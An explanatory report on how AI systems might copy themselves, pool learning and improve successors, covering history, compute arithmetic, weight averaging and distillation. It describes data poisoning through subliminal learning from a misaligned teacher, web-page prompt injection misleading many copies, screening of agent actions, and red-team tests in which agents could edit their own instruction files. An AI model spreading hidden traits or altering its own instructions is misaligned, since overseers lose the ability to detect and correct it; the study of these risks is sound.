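# Networked, self-improving machine intelligence: how AI systems might copy themselves, share what they learn, work as one and build their successors

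## The idea, its origins and the claims it combines

Networked, self-improving machine intelligence is the prospect that AI systems will link up, pool what they learn and keep building better versions of themselves, instead of remaining separate individuals as people do. In the usual account, a company builds one very capable system and copies it a million times. Whatever one copy finds out, the others soon know, and together they can do work that no single copy could manage. Some of that work is AI research, so they design a stronger system, and the company copies that one too. Some writers picture the result as a single mind spread over many machines, a "hivemind". Others expect something closer to an economy, in which many artificial workers cooperate, compete and trade.

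The subject's ideas come from engineering, philosophy and a good deal of science fiction, so its vocabulary is loose. A few terms need defining before the history makes sense.

### Basic terms

Most of the AI systems in question are language models. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, where a piece is a word or part of one. A program picks one piece, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this to build up an answer or a computer program. Numbers called weights determine how the model turns input into output, and large models have many billions of them. During training, software adjusts the weights a little at a time, using enormous quantities of text and practice tasks, until the output improves. Developers then normally freeze the weights and keep them as a set of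 files.

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own conversation or task in memory. Thousands of people can use the same model at once because each of them gets a separate instance. These instances all run on identical weights but differ in their context, which is the text and data an instance has available while it works. Suppose an instance spends an afternoon looking for a fault in a company's payroll software. Its context includes the error messages, the files it opened and its notes on which repairs failed. The session doesn't change the weights, and the context is lost when the session closes unless somebody saves it. Without that saved context, a second instance working on the same fault the next day has to start over.

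An agent is an instance that is given a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and acts over many steps. At each step, ordinary software carries out the action the model's output calls for, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. This loop can go on for hours. A collective is a set of agents that exchange information and work on common tasks, whether or not it counts as one mind.

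"Hivemind" is the hardest of these terms to define. *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, by Danaher and Petersen, is about humans who might merge through technology, but its distinctions also apply to machines. In the broad sense, a hivemind exists wherever individual agents together form a further agent of some moral significance, so couples and companies can qualify. In the narrow sense, the members have dissolved into the whole and can no longer be recovered as separate agents. Danaher and Petersen regard the difference as one of degree. They also distinguish rational unity, where members share beliefs, aims and deliberation, from unity of experience, where members in some sense see and feel the same thing. Experience is much harder to assess in machines, so this report bases its working definition on rational unity and uses "hivemind" to mean a collective so closely linked that its members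 share memory and goals and act as one agent.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets the threshold at the median person's ability. It notes that current models already outperform people in many respects but are not general enough to count as AGI, so the first AGI would be superhuman at many things from the start.

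A superintelligence is an AI system, single or collective, that outperforms large groups of human experts on nearly all tasks. Genewein and colleagues compare it to a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform them, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because they could otherwise build a superintelligence and give it the problem. Genewein and colleagues chose such a high threshold partly to avoid having to define where an individual stops and a collective begins. On their account, a single superintelligence might consist of millions of instances.

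Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help more with building the next ones. One generation may write code, run experiments or produce training data for the next, with people involved at any number of points. The word "self" is a little misleading, because no system has to rewrite its own weights. An intelligence explosion is the special case in which each round of progress comes faster than the last.

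### Where the idea comes from

People imagined a planetary machine mind long before they had computers. Kevin Kelly's *Many Species, One Mind* describes a book by the historian George Dyson that collects such visions from Leibniz, Charles Babbage, Samuel Butler and the novelist Olaf Stapledon. Dyson reduced the possible human futures to two questions, the second of which was "Do we remain of many minds, or merge into one?" Stapledon also seems to have introduced the phrase "group mind" to science fiction, in *Last and First Men* (1930). Edmond Hamilton used "hive mind" in a 1942 story, as a comparison with bees. Since 1989 the standard example has been the Borg, the *Star Trek* species that absorbs other peoples into a single collective.

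The self-improvement half of the vision can be traced more exactly, to an argument the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design machines better than itself. Those machines could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

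In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected that machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and devoted much of the paper to a theory of how brains handle meaning. He declined to speculate about the machines that would come after it, writing "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" His argument for an intelligence explosion involves one machine and its descendants. The argument would be no stronger or weaker if only one such machine existed at any time and it had no connection to anything else.

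Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added networks to the idea in a paper he gave at a 1993 symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's passage at length and agreed with its core. He used "the Singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence starts to drive progress, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought such intelligence could arise in several ways. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as superhumanly intelligent entities. The links between people and computers might grow so close that the users themselves counted as superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human brain.

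In that second route, Vinge's network included both people and machines. He called this "intelligence amplification", which he contrasted with AI and suspected was the easier route. He wanted local networks that would make a human team more effective than its members, and he regarded such a team as a "combination organism". He also thought people badly underrated the Internet, which already connected millions of intelligent agents, its users. In an aside, he came closer to describing a network of machines alone, writing that if networking spread far enough into everyday devices, "it may seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly awakened."

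Later in the same essay, Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast. "Strong superhumanity" is more than a gain in speed. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand years, would produce any human insight. He expected strongly superhuman beings to communicate at bandwidths far beyond speech or writing. He asked what happens to the idea of a self "when pieces of ego can be copied and merged", and wondered whether a future ethics might distinguish self from other by the bandwidth of the connection between them. Vinge was describing the hivemind idea without naming it, and he treated it as an essential feature of the world after the Singularity.

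He returned to the network route in a 2012 talk, by which time social media had given him many examples. He now thought the combination of computer networks and humanity was the path most clearly producing results. He proposed classifying the resulting group minds, which included Wikipedia, by whether they grew from the bottom up or were organised from above, how many members they had (from two people to seven billion), how long they lasted, how quickly they could change their aims, who governed them and whether they were malignant. The members he had in mind were still mostly people, connected by software.

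Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, repeated Good's idea in *After Life*, where he wrote that our descendants "will design their yet smarter progeny". Elsewhere he combined improvement and merger more closely than most texts of the period did. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, an essay hostile to this line of thinking, quotes his description of a "supercivilization" that joins all the life of the solar system, "constantly improving and extending itself" as it spreads outward. If it met another supercivilization, the two might negotiate a merger, needing only a way to translate between their memories. The process might eventually turn the universe into "an extended thinking entity".

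Gregory Paul, a palaeontologist and illustrator of dinosaurs, and Earl Cox, a specialist in applied AI, took the idea to a popular audience in *Beyond humanity* (1996). They proposed that minds leave biology behind to escape human suffering and death. They held that conscious thought is entirely physical and that people will eventually understand it well enough to replicate it. The publisher's press release, which Enigl (1996) forwarded to a mailing list under the title *Reverse Engineering of God*, predicted that machine intelligence would replace human intelligence within the lifetime of many people then living. It also advertised an account of "the ultimate Internet, the direct co-mingling of human consciousness in electronic computer systems". This kind of merger joins human minds that have moved into computers, so it differs from a network of machines that were never human.

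Paul returned to the theme nearly twenty years later, when the website Edge asked many contributors what they thought about machines that think. Paul (2015), in *What Will AI's Think About Old-Fashioned Human Minds?*, argued that if the technology for artificial conscious minds ever works, people will build them even if governments forbid it. He compared the debate about whether they should to nineteenth-century arguments over flying machines. He wrote of "cyberminds" and a "cyber civilization", and advised humans to join it by uploading themselves into "rapidly improving cyberbrains". The essay describes a kind of self-improvement and a society of machine minds, but not hiveminds, and readers who cite it for hiveminds are adding that idea themselves. Another answer published by Edge put more emphasis on connection, arguing that intelligence "does not reach its full power in small units"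 and that a society can be smarter than a person.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the field its standard classification, which has three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster, which is close to Vinge's weak superhumanity. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing thinking system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter qualitatively, roughly as a human is smarter than Vinge's dog. Bostrom thought that any of these forms could in time build the others, and that a collective superintelligence might become a single unified intellect if its members were integrated tightly enough. In this scheme, a hivemind is the most tightly integrated form of collective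 superintelligence.

By 2026 a technical report from a leading laboratory had made the comparison with science fiction. Genewein and colleagues write that societies of superintelligent systems might be huge collectives of nearly identical sub-agents that continuously share knowledge and cooperate to an extreme degree, in some ways like the Borg. This is one of several possibilities they offer, and another is a shifting, market-like order of very diverse specialists.

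### Five claims in one

Taken apart, the vision contains five separate claims:

1. Machine minds can be copied, complete with what they have learned.
2. They can share what they learn, so that the experience of one becomes available to all.
3. Together they outperform any one of them.
4. They can improve their successors.
5. These effects strengthen one another.

The texts above rely on different claims from this list. Good's intelligence explosion needs only the fourth and an assumption about how fast improvements follow one another. Vinge's network of people and computers depends on the third, and his remarks about pieces of ego depend on the first two. A hivemind is deliberately left off the list because all five claims could hold for a society of machines that stay distinct and pursue different goals.

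Each claim can be true or false independently of the others. A chess program can run on ten million phones without any copy learning from another. Nobody can copy a chemist, yet chemists share what they learn through journals and teaching. Sharing does not guarantee better joint work, since a committee whose members have all read the same mistaken memo may do no better than any one of them. People who never speak to each other can still do well as a group if someone averages their guesses about a quantity and their errors cancel.

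The two properties in the title, "networked" and "self-improving", can also occur separately. A bank might set twenty agents to translate its old accounting software into a modern programming language. The agents would divide up the files, keep a shared list of problems and check one another's work, and they would finish far sooner than one agent could. They would be a collective by any reasonable definition. But the job would not change the underlying model's weights or anything about the next model, so the bank could run the same arrangement for years without any AI system getting better.

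AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, is an example of self-improvement without a team of agents dividing up the work. Its neural network proposes moves and judges positions, and a search procedure looks ahead from those proposals and usually finds stronger moves. The same network plays both sides of the board, and it trains on the moves the search preferred and on who won. The improved network guides the next round of games, which yields better training material. Genewein and colleagues use AlphaZero to explain recursive improvement through training data that a system generates itself.

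The fifth claim concerns how the other four interact. Genewein and colleagues describe the main loop. If AI systems speed up AI research, that research makes it possible to run more systems, and faster and perhaps more capable ones, which speed up research further. They list groups of agents and recursive improvement as two pathways from AGI to superintelligence, alongside scaling and new kinds of algorithm, and note that progress on several pathways at once could compound rather than add up. The loop can also fail even if its parts work. If each better model needs far more computing power to run, fewer copies can run on the same hardware. If larger groups spend more of their effort on coordination, each extra copy contributes less. Some parts may also contribute much more than others. Copying might speed up research, for example, while shared experience adds very little.

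## What changes when a mind can be copied

Copying is the least speculative of the five claims, because AI companies do it every time a customer opens a new conversation. A model's weights are files, so an engineer can duplicate them exactly, move them to another data centre or store them, and each copy includes everything training put into the original. By contrast, a hospital that wants a second surgeon has to find someone who has already trained for a decade or more.

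An engineer can also copy the context if she saves it. With the faulty payroll software, she could start ten instances from the point the first one had reached, have each try a different repair, and keep the repair that works. She could also stop the job on Friday and resume it on Monday, or go back to a state saved before a bad decision.

### What digital minds gain, and what they lack

Genewein and colleagues compare an AI system's code to DNA and its memory state to the experiences of a lifetime. A computer can copy both without loss, which they count among six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with more computing power. Such copying lets an operator keep backups and start or stop instances as demand changes. The same AI can also run on any sufficiently powerful computer, a property called substrate independence. Its operator could move it to faster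 or cheaper hardware, perhaps while it is running, or spread its parts over several kinds of machine.

Each instance also has three advantages of its own. Its input and output are fast, and today's language models can take in several books in seconds. More computing power speeds up its internal processing, either by making each step faster or by running more steps in parallel. Its working memory can be far larger than a person's, and current models have already memorised large parts of the internet. Sixth, instances can share experience at high bandwidth, since operators can record one instance's inputs and actions and use them to train others.

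In the same report, Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that digital systems have some disadvantages. Analogue computing could in principle use less energy, and a digital system has to convert signals to and from digital form whenever it deals with the physical world. They also cite the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that slow human communication is partly a strength. People can take in and give out very little information compared with what their brains process, so they have to form compact, abstract models of the world and of one another. A machine that can take in information much faster has less need of such abstractions and may never form them. Training on human writing seems to give models many human abstractions ready-made, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

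### How many copies one cluster can run

Training a large model takes far more computing than any one use of it, so a company that has just finished training owns enough hardware to run a great many copies. A standard rule of thumb shows roughly how many. Let N be the number of weights and D the number of tokens (the pieces of text) in the training data. Running the model on one token takes about 2 arithmetic operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Training also requires a pass backwards through the network to work out how each weight should change, which costs about twice as much again. That makes 6 operations per weight per token:

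- training on D tokens: about 6 × N × D operations
- generating one token: about 2 × N operations

Dividing the first by the second gives 3D. In the time that training took, the cluster that trained the model can therefore generate about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. N cancels out, so the result doesn't depend on the model's size.

Suppose D is 20 trillion and training took 90 days. In the next 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the cluster could generate 60 trillion tokens, which is about 7.7 million tokens a second. If each instance produces 100 tokens a second, far faster than anyone types, the cluster can run about 77,000 instances at once.

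This estimate rests on four assumptions, none of which holds exactly: the company uses the whole cluster to run copies, the chips run them as efficiently as they handled training, contexts are short, and ordinary text training accounted for nearly all of the computing.

Memory is the first problem. To generate a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which can take longer than the arithmetic. Genewein and colleagues warn that the time spent moving data can become the dominant factor as models grow. Operators reduce the problem by running many instances together, so that one fetch serves all of them, but each instance needs memory for its own context. Longer contexts therefore leave room for fewer instances. They also add arithmetic, because most current models compare each new token with all the earlier ones. An agent working through a large codebase has to process everything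 it reads, and those tokens count toward the 60 trillion.

Reinforcement learning can raise the estimate. In this training, a model practises tasks and software strengthens whatever led to success. Genewein and colleagues report that later training stages, often built on such tasks, have started to match and overtake the initial text training in the amount of computing they use. If a laboratory uses as much computing for reinforcement learning as for text and still finishes both in 90 days, its cluster must be twice as large as the formula implies, which is enough to run about 154,000 instances.

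The same amount of money also buys more copies over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload to a quarter or less each year. If that continued, work costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They add that more advanced systems might each need much more computing, which would partly offset the growth in the number of copies.

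By its own count, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, September 2026). The agents made more than a billion decisions that month. Software screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 actions. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* specifies that the count covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so it is not a total for the company, and it excludes every instance that customers were running.

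### A company staffed by copies

In his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel considers what a business could do with minds that can be copied. Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, argues that people think too much about how smart each future AI will be and too little about the advantages of being digital. He imagines a company in which AGIs hold every job, including management. He gives a 25 percent chance that the essay "roughly describes" how such firms will work.

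Companies now spend years finding and training good people, whereas an automated firm could buy computing power and run more copies of its best worker. Google might have a million engineers equal to Jeff Dean or Noam Shazeer, two of its most admired, with their judgement and unwritten know-how. Because the firm could spread the cost of training over all the copies, it could afford to give the original far more expertise than any person has time to acquire. It could also copy a whole team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

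Patel expects management to change even more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees and relies on filtered reports. Copies of an "AI Sundar" could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, review every change to its software and conduct every negotiation according to one plan. This would eliminate what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue their own aims at the company's expense. A successful firm could also copy itself. Patel takes this point from the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued that exceptional corporations don't clone themselves because they consist of people, whom nobody can copy.

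He doesn't think a single company will inevitably run the whole economy, because a firm's internal plans need correcting from outside, by profits and losses, and a firm that grows too large may lose touch with its market. He also expects one version of the principal-agent problem to get worse, because the AI managers would know everything about the business and the shareholders would know no more than they do now.

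This is persuasive as an argument about labour. Genewein and colleagues likewise suggest that an AI chief executive could in some sense "talk" to every employee, making deep hierarchies less necessary. They reckon that a laboratory could run about twenty times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing new hardware, whereas training more human researchers takes years.

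New ideas are harder to multiply than working hours. The thousandth copy of a brilliant engineer would mostly add hours to a project, because the first copy already brought that engineer's way of thinking. Genewein and colleagues note that running more instances of a system doesn't make any one of them more intelligent, although a large organisation of them might be much more capable than its members. Human organisations benefit both from working in parallel and from differences between their specialists. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how far a group of nearly identical language models can benefit from such differences.

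Copies differ a little in what they produce, because the program that picks each token usually does so partly at random. This variation helps if the model has some chance of finding a solution. If one attempt at a proof has a 1 percent chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100), and five hundred have a 99 percent chance. Somebody must still be able to recognise the correct proof. But if the proof depends on a concept the model cannot form, every attempt will fail, no matter how many copies try.

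Genewein and colleagues illustrate this worry by imagining a modern model trained on just as much text, but with its science restricted to what people knew before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. Today's models may be similarly confined to the concepts people have already worked out. Even so, Genewein and colleagues think a large collective might become superintelligent while each member stayed near human level.

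Patel would answer that sheer numbers produce new ideas. He cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who found that larger and better-connected societies innovate more, partly through lucky mistakes. But the people in those societies had different upbringings and trades. An automated firm would have to create similar differences by training its copies separately or giving them different material, and it would then lose some of the uniformity that Patel counts as a strength.

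The gain from extra labour is also limited by the work that copies can't do. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If human review takes up a tenth of a project's time and can't be sped up, the whole project can't go more than ten times faster, however many copies work on it.

Copying a mind also copies its faults. A human accountant who misreads a tax rule harms the clients of one office. If the same mistake is in a model's weights, it can appear in every office that uses the model, and a second instance asked to check the work may well approve it. A hidden instruction on a web page that misleads one instance is likely to mislead many others. This is a particular problem for Patel's AI Sundar, because if his judgement about some market is poor, the 30,000 middle managers who might have objected now share it. Copying does make a fault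 easier to fix once somebody notices it, because the developer can correct one set of weights and replace every copy.

### Copies that would die for one another

Carl Shulman worked out how copying might affect loyalty fifteen years before Patel. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) discusses emulations, software models of human brains accurate enough to do a person's work. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He extended the argument to intelligent software in general in a talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010).

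The first gain Shulman describes comes from saved states. People work much better at some times than at others, depending on sleep, boredom and distraction. An employer could save an emulation's state regularly and find the one in which it worked best. For each short task, the employer would start a copy from that state and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on jobs of under an hour. For longer jobs, the employer could save a new state after the emulation had learned the background and copy that instead.

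Shulman expected more from experiments in education. A superorganism could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could test changes to the emulation software in the same way, although he expected most changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. The scheme depends on members who accept deletion. Shulman thought some people already hold views that would allow them to accept it. Some believe they survive if a close enough copy does, while others, like a soldier who would die for her country, care more about a cause than about their own survival.

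If anyone could copy a skilled worker, competition would push wages down until they barely covered the rent on the hardware that runs the copies. A lineage with even a modest advantage could then outbid the others for computing power, so superorganisms could come to make up most of the population.

Shulman considered stable motives the most important trait. Copies start with the loyalties of the saved original, and its owners can test those loyalties exhaustively in staged situations. If they replace each copy before its experiences change its values, they can staff an entire army, police force or civil service with copies that all want the same thing. Shulman saw that this could support a permanent totalitarian state. It could also make treaties enforceable, because rival powers could send joint inspection teams of copies and reset them afterwards so that they carried no secrets home. The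 economist Robin Hanson, whose work on emulations Shulman used, replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* on Overcoming Bias. He said the institute that published Shulman's paper expected a single powerful mind to rule the world soon, and he treated the paper as an auxiliary argument for that view.

Language models already provide the first of these gains. Every new session starts from the same frozen weights, and companies constantly end sessions without having to select for a willingness to be deleted. The claims about loyalty are weaker. Identical motives don't guarantee common aims, since two copies of a miser may each want all the money, so Shulman's argument also requires copies that are willing to sacrifice themselves. He also relies heavily on testing. If the staged situations fail to expose a flaw in the original, every official copied from it will have the same flaw, and restoring the saved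 copy won't remove it.

Resetting also erases what a copy discovered that day, so officials who are reset each morning have to learn their district again. If they serve long enough to learn it, their loyalties may drift. Shulman's method of saving a new state after each round of learning eases this problem, but the owners would have to test that state's loyalties before they could trust it.

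## How machines can share what they learn

Shulman's resettable officials would have less to relearn if each could pass on what it learned to all the others. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues that digital minds, unlike biological ones, can pool their learning directly.

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) argues that digital computers use a lot of energy and need very precise manufacture, but in return they can all run exactly the same model. He contrasts them with low-power analogue hardware that learns to exploit the quirks of its own circuits, much as a brain does. He calls this kind of computation mortal because the knowledge dies with the device. A newer device can acquire some of that knowledge only by imitating the older one's outputs, which Hinton describes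 as slow and painful.

Digital copies can share what they learn faster, by averaging the changes to their weights. Thousands of identical agents can each study a different dataset and, after averaging, all benefit from every dataset. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In the abstract of his 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, he described digital models as millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information.

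Machines can transfer raw information much faster than people can. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 16 trillion bits, which a network link carrying 100 gigabits a second can move in 160 seconds. For speech, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, found an average rate of about 39 bits a second across 17 languages. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, each syllable conveys 5 to 8 bits, equivalent to picking out one possibility from between 32 and 256. Multiplying the bits per syllable by the number of syllables a second gives nearly the same rate for every language. Someone who talked for eight hours a day for fifty years would convey about 20 billion bits, which the network link could carry in a fifth of a second.

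This comparison exaggerates the gap because it uses two different measures. The figure for speech counts only what a listener couldn't have predicted, while the figure for weights is the size of a file, much of which may be redundant. Hinton's own estimate for weights is lower, though still enormously higher than the figure for speech. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes him saying on a podcast that copies with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits, or about one bit per connection.

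Moving a file is much easier than combining what two files contain. Suppose one copy of a model has learned Portuguese tax law and another has learned to repair payroll software. Sending the first copy's weights to the second takes under three minutes, but it overwrites everything the second had learned about payroll. To get one model with both skills, engineers have to combine the two sets of changes without damaging either. They can do this using the weights, text or the numbers a model computes while it runs.

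### Averaging weights

Hinton's scheme already works in one setting, the ordinary training of a large model. Many groups of chips each hold an identical copy of the model. Each copy reads a different batch of text and calculates a gradient, a list of how far and in which direction each weight should move to reduce the model's errors. The system averages the gradients and applies the same change to every copy, so the copies stay identical. If the batches are the same size, the average is the same, apart from rounding, as the gradient a single machine would get from all the batches together. However, the copies have to exchange data at every step.

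Federated learning reduces the traffic by letting each copy train on its own for a while. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google set out the standard method, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017). A server sends the current weights to K devices, such as phones. Each device trains its copy on its own data and sends back the new weights, and the server combines them:

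w_new = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + … + (n_K/n) × w_K

Here w₁ is the set of weights that device 1 returns, n₁ is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total over all the devices. The server sends w_new to the devices and the cycle repeats. Suppose one weight starts at 0.50. A device with 100 examples raises it to 0.54, and a device with 300 examples lowers it to 0.46. The new value is 0.25 × 0.54 + 0.75 × 0.46, or 0.48. The examples stay on the devices, which is why companies with privacy obligations use the method.

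In the Korean-language OhmyNews article *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* (roughly, "Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), a physicist criticises Hinton's account. He asks what should happen when one server's experience favours raising a weight and another's favours lowering it. This happens all the time in ordinary training, and the average is the right compromise for the combined data. The objection is stronger when copies have trained separately for a long time, because a weight averaged from two specialised copies may suit neither. He also doubts that copies on different hardware are ever identical to the last bit, since parallel chips can round their sums differently. He is right, but training tolerates such small errors, so this only slightly weakens Hinton's argument.

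If 10,000 copies of a model are averaged equally and only one has learned a fact, the average contains only a ten-thousandth of the change that copy made to its weights. Averaging therefore doesn't fit Hinton's comparison of digital copies to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. A fact that many copies encounter will survive averaging. To keep a discovery that only one copy made, a developer has to notice that it matters and deliberately train the model on it.

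Averaging also requires copies that started with the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks on separate samples of handwritten digits and then averaged them. The average did better on the full dataset than either network alone when both had begun with the same random weights, but worse than either when they had begun with different ones. Two networks can learn the same skill but store it in different places, so a weight that helps detect vertical strokes in one may help detect loops in the other. Averaging those two weights gives a value that suits neither network. Genewein and colleagues therefore limit this form of sharing to homogeneous instances.

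Copies of a model can train separately for quite a long time before combining what they have learned, at least early in training. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small language models with eight groups of chips that combined their results only once every 500 steps. The models did as well as ones whose chips had communicated at every step. But all eight groups were learning the same task, predicting general web text, so their changes were unlikely to conflict.

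Model merging applies the same idea to finished specialists. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco et al., 2023) described a simple version. An engineer takes a model trained for some task and subtracts the weights of the general model it came from, which leaves a "task vector", the change that the training made. Adding the task vectors for two skills to the general model often gives it both, but sometimes the vectors interfere. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav et al., 2023) found that this happens partly because training changed the same weight in opposite directions in different specialists, which is the physicist's objection again. Its method discards the smallest changes, decides for each weight whether the total change is larger upward or downward, and averages only the changes in that direction. This improves the merged model but discards part of what some specialists learned.

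Sharing through weights also runs into catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills when it trains on something new. Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024), in *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*, explain that typical machine learning assumes all the examples are available from the start. If tasks arrive one after another, training on the latest can change weights that an earlier one relied on. They list three kinds of remedy. Replay methods mix old examples in with the new ones, regularisation methods discourage changes to weights that mattered before, and parameter isolation reserves different parts of the network for different tasks. All three need extra computing or memory, and researchers have only recently begun to work out which ones suit small devices.

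### Learning by imitation

When two models are too different to average, one can learn from the other's outputs. This is called distillation, which Hinton helped to develop with Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). The older model, the "teacher", processes a large set of inputs. Training then adjusts the "student" until its outputs match the teacher's. The student can be smaller than the teacher and have a completely different design.

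The best material for training a student model is the teacher's full set of probabilities for the next word. After the words "The patient has a high", a teacher might give "fever" 60 percent, "temperature" 25 percent and "pulse" 5 percent. These probabilities show the student which words would be reasonable and how reasonable each one is, while ordinary text shows only the word its author wrote. Someone who can reach the teacher only through a chat service usually gets just the text, so their student needs many more examples to learn the same thing.

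Distillation resembles the slow education that Hinton attributes to mortal hardware, although computers can do it with billions of examples. It can transfer only what the chosen inputs bring out. A student trained on the teacher's answers to medical questions won't learn to play chess, even if the teacher plays well. The student also picks up the teacher's mistakes.

Records of what an agent did have another weakness as training material. Genewein and colleagues note that a learner watching another agent's decisions may not see causes it needs to know about. For example, a log might show an instance typing the correct door code at the first attempt but omit the message where it read the code. A model trained on many such logs may learn to enter a code confidently without learning to find out what the code is.

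Distillation sometimes transfers more than anyone intended, as Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and filtered out everything except numbers in the right format. They then trained a fresh copy of the model, without the instruction, on 10,000 of these lists. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal, it named the owl about 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before training. Training on numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

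The same thing happened with a more dangerous trait. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher whose answers had become hostile and unethical after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its lists. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to almost 10 percent of neutral questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Students in the comparison groups did so less than 1 percent of the time.

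The effect depended on a common base. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano had little effect on a student built on Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and most other mixed pairs failed too. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did affect each other, and Cloud and colleagues report that these two models started from the same weights. They also proved a theorem that helps explain the pattern. If teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher has taken one small training step, then a small step of training on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it where it is. This holds even if the outputs have nothing to do with the trait.

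The student also had to be trained on the numbers. When Cloud and colleagues only placed the lists in a model's context, the model didn't acquire the preference. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Schrodi and colleagues, found the effect fragile, since rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. So a hidden trait is unlikely to spread through every document a model writes. The risk is greatest when a company trains new versions of a model on text from older versions with the same base, which is common and convenient. Checking that text for offensive content would not reveal the trait.

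### Notes, skills and memory files

Text is the simplest way to share, and it doesn't require changing any weights. The first instance to work on the faulty payroll software could leave a note saying that the error comes from the overtime module and that nobody should restart the database during the nightly backup. A later instance can read the note into its context and continue from there, even if the two instances run on models from rival companies. A person can also read, correct or delete the note, which isn't possible with a change spread over a trillion weights.

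Genewein and colleagues treat this as a machine version of human culture. They say any stored output that saves effort later can be part of that culture, including software tools, proofs, simulators and an agent's rough notes. They describe putting useful material in a model's context as a very potent way to boost its general capabilities.

*Voyager* (2023), by Wang and colleagues, shows how agents can store skills as well as facts. They connected the language model GPT-4 to the video game Minecraft and had it write short programs for tasks such as making a tool or fighting a zombie. Each program that worked went into a library with a description of what it did. For each new task, software searched the descriptions and gave the model the closest matches, which it could combine into longer programs. Without the library, progress levelled off. Wang and colleagues also gave the finished library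 to a different agent, AutoGPT, which then did better on new tasks. Programs suit this kind of sharing well because one agent can test a program before storing it, and another can run it without knowing how the first arrived at it.

Agents can use similar stores in less controlled settings. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, messaging and a lasting memory. Twenty researchers gave the agents work and tried to make them fail. Each agent had its own virtual machine with a file of long-term memories, a daily log and a tool for searching both. When an agent's context was about to overflow, the software prompted it to save anything important before compressing the rest. The agents could also change their later behaviour by editing the files that held their operating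 instructions, which OpenClaw put into the context at every turn.

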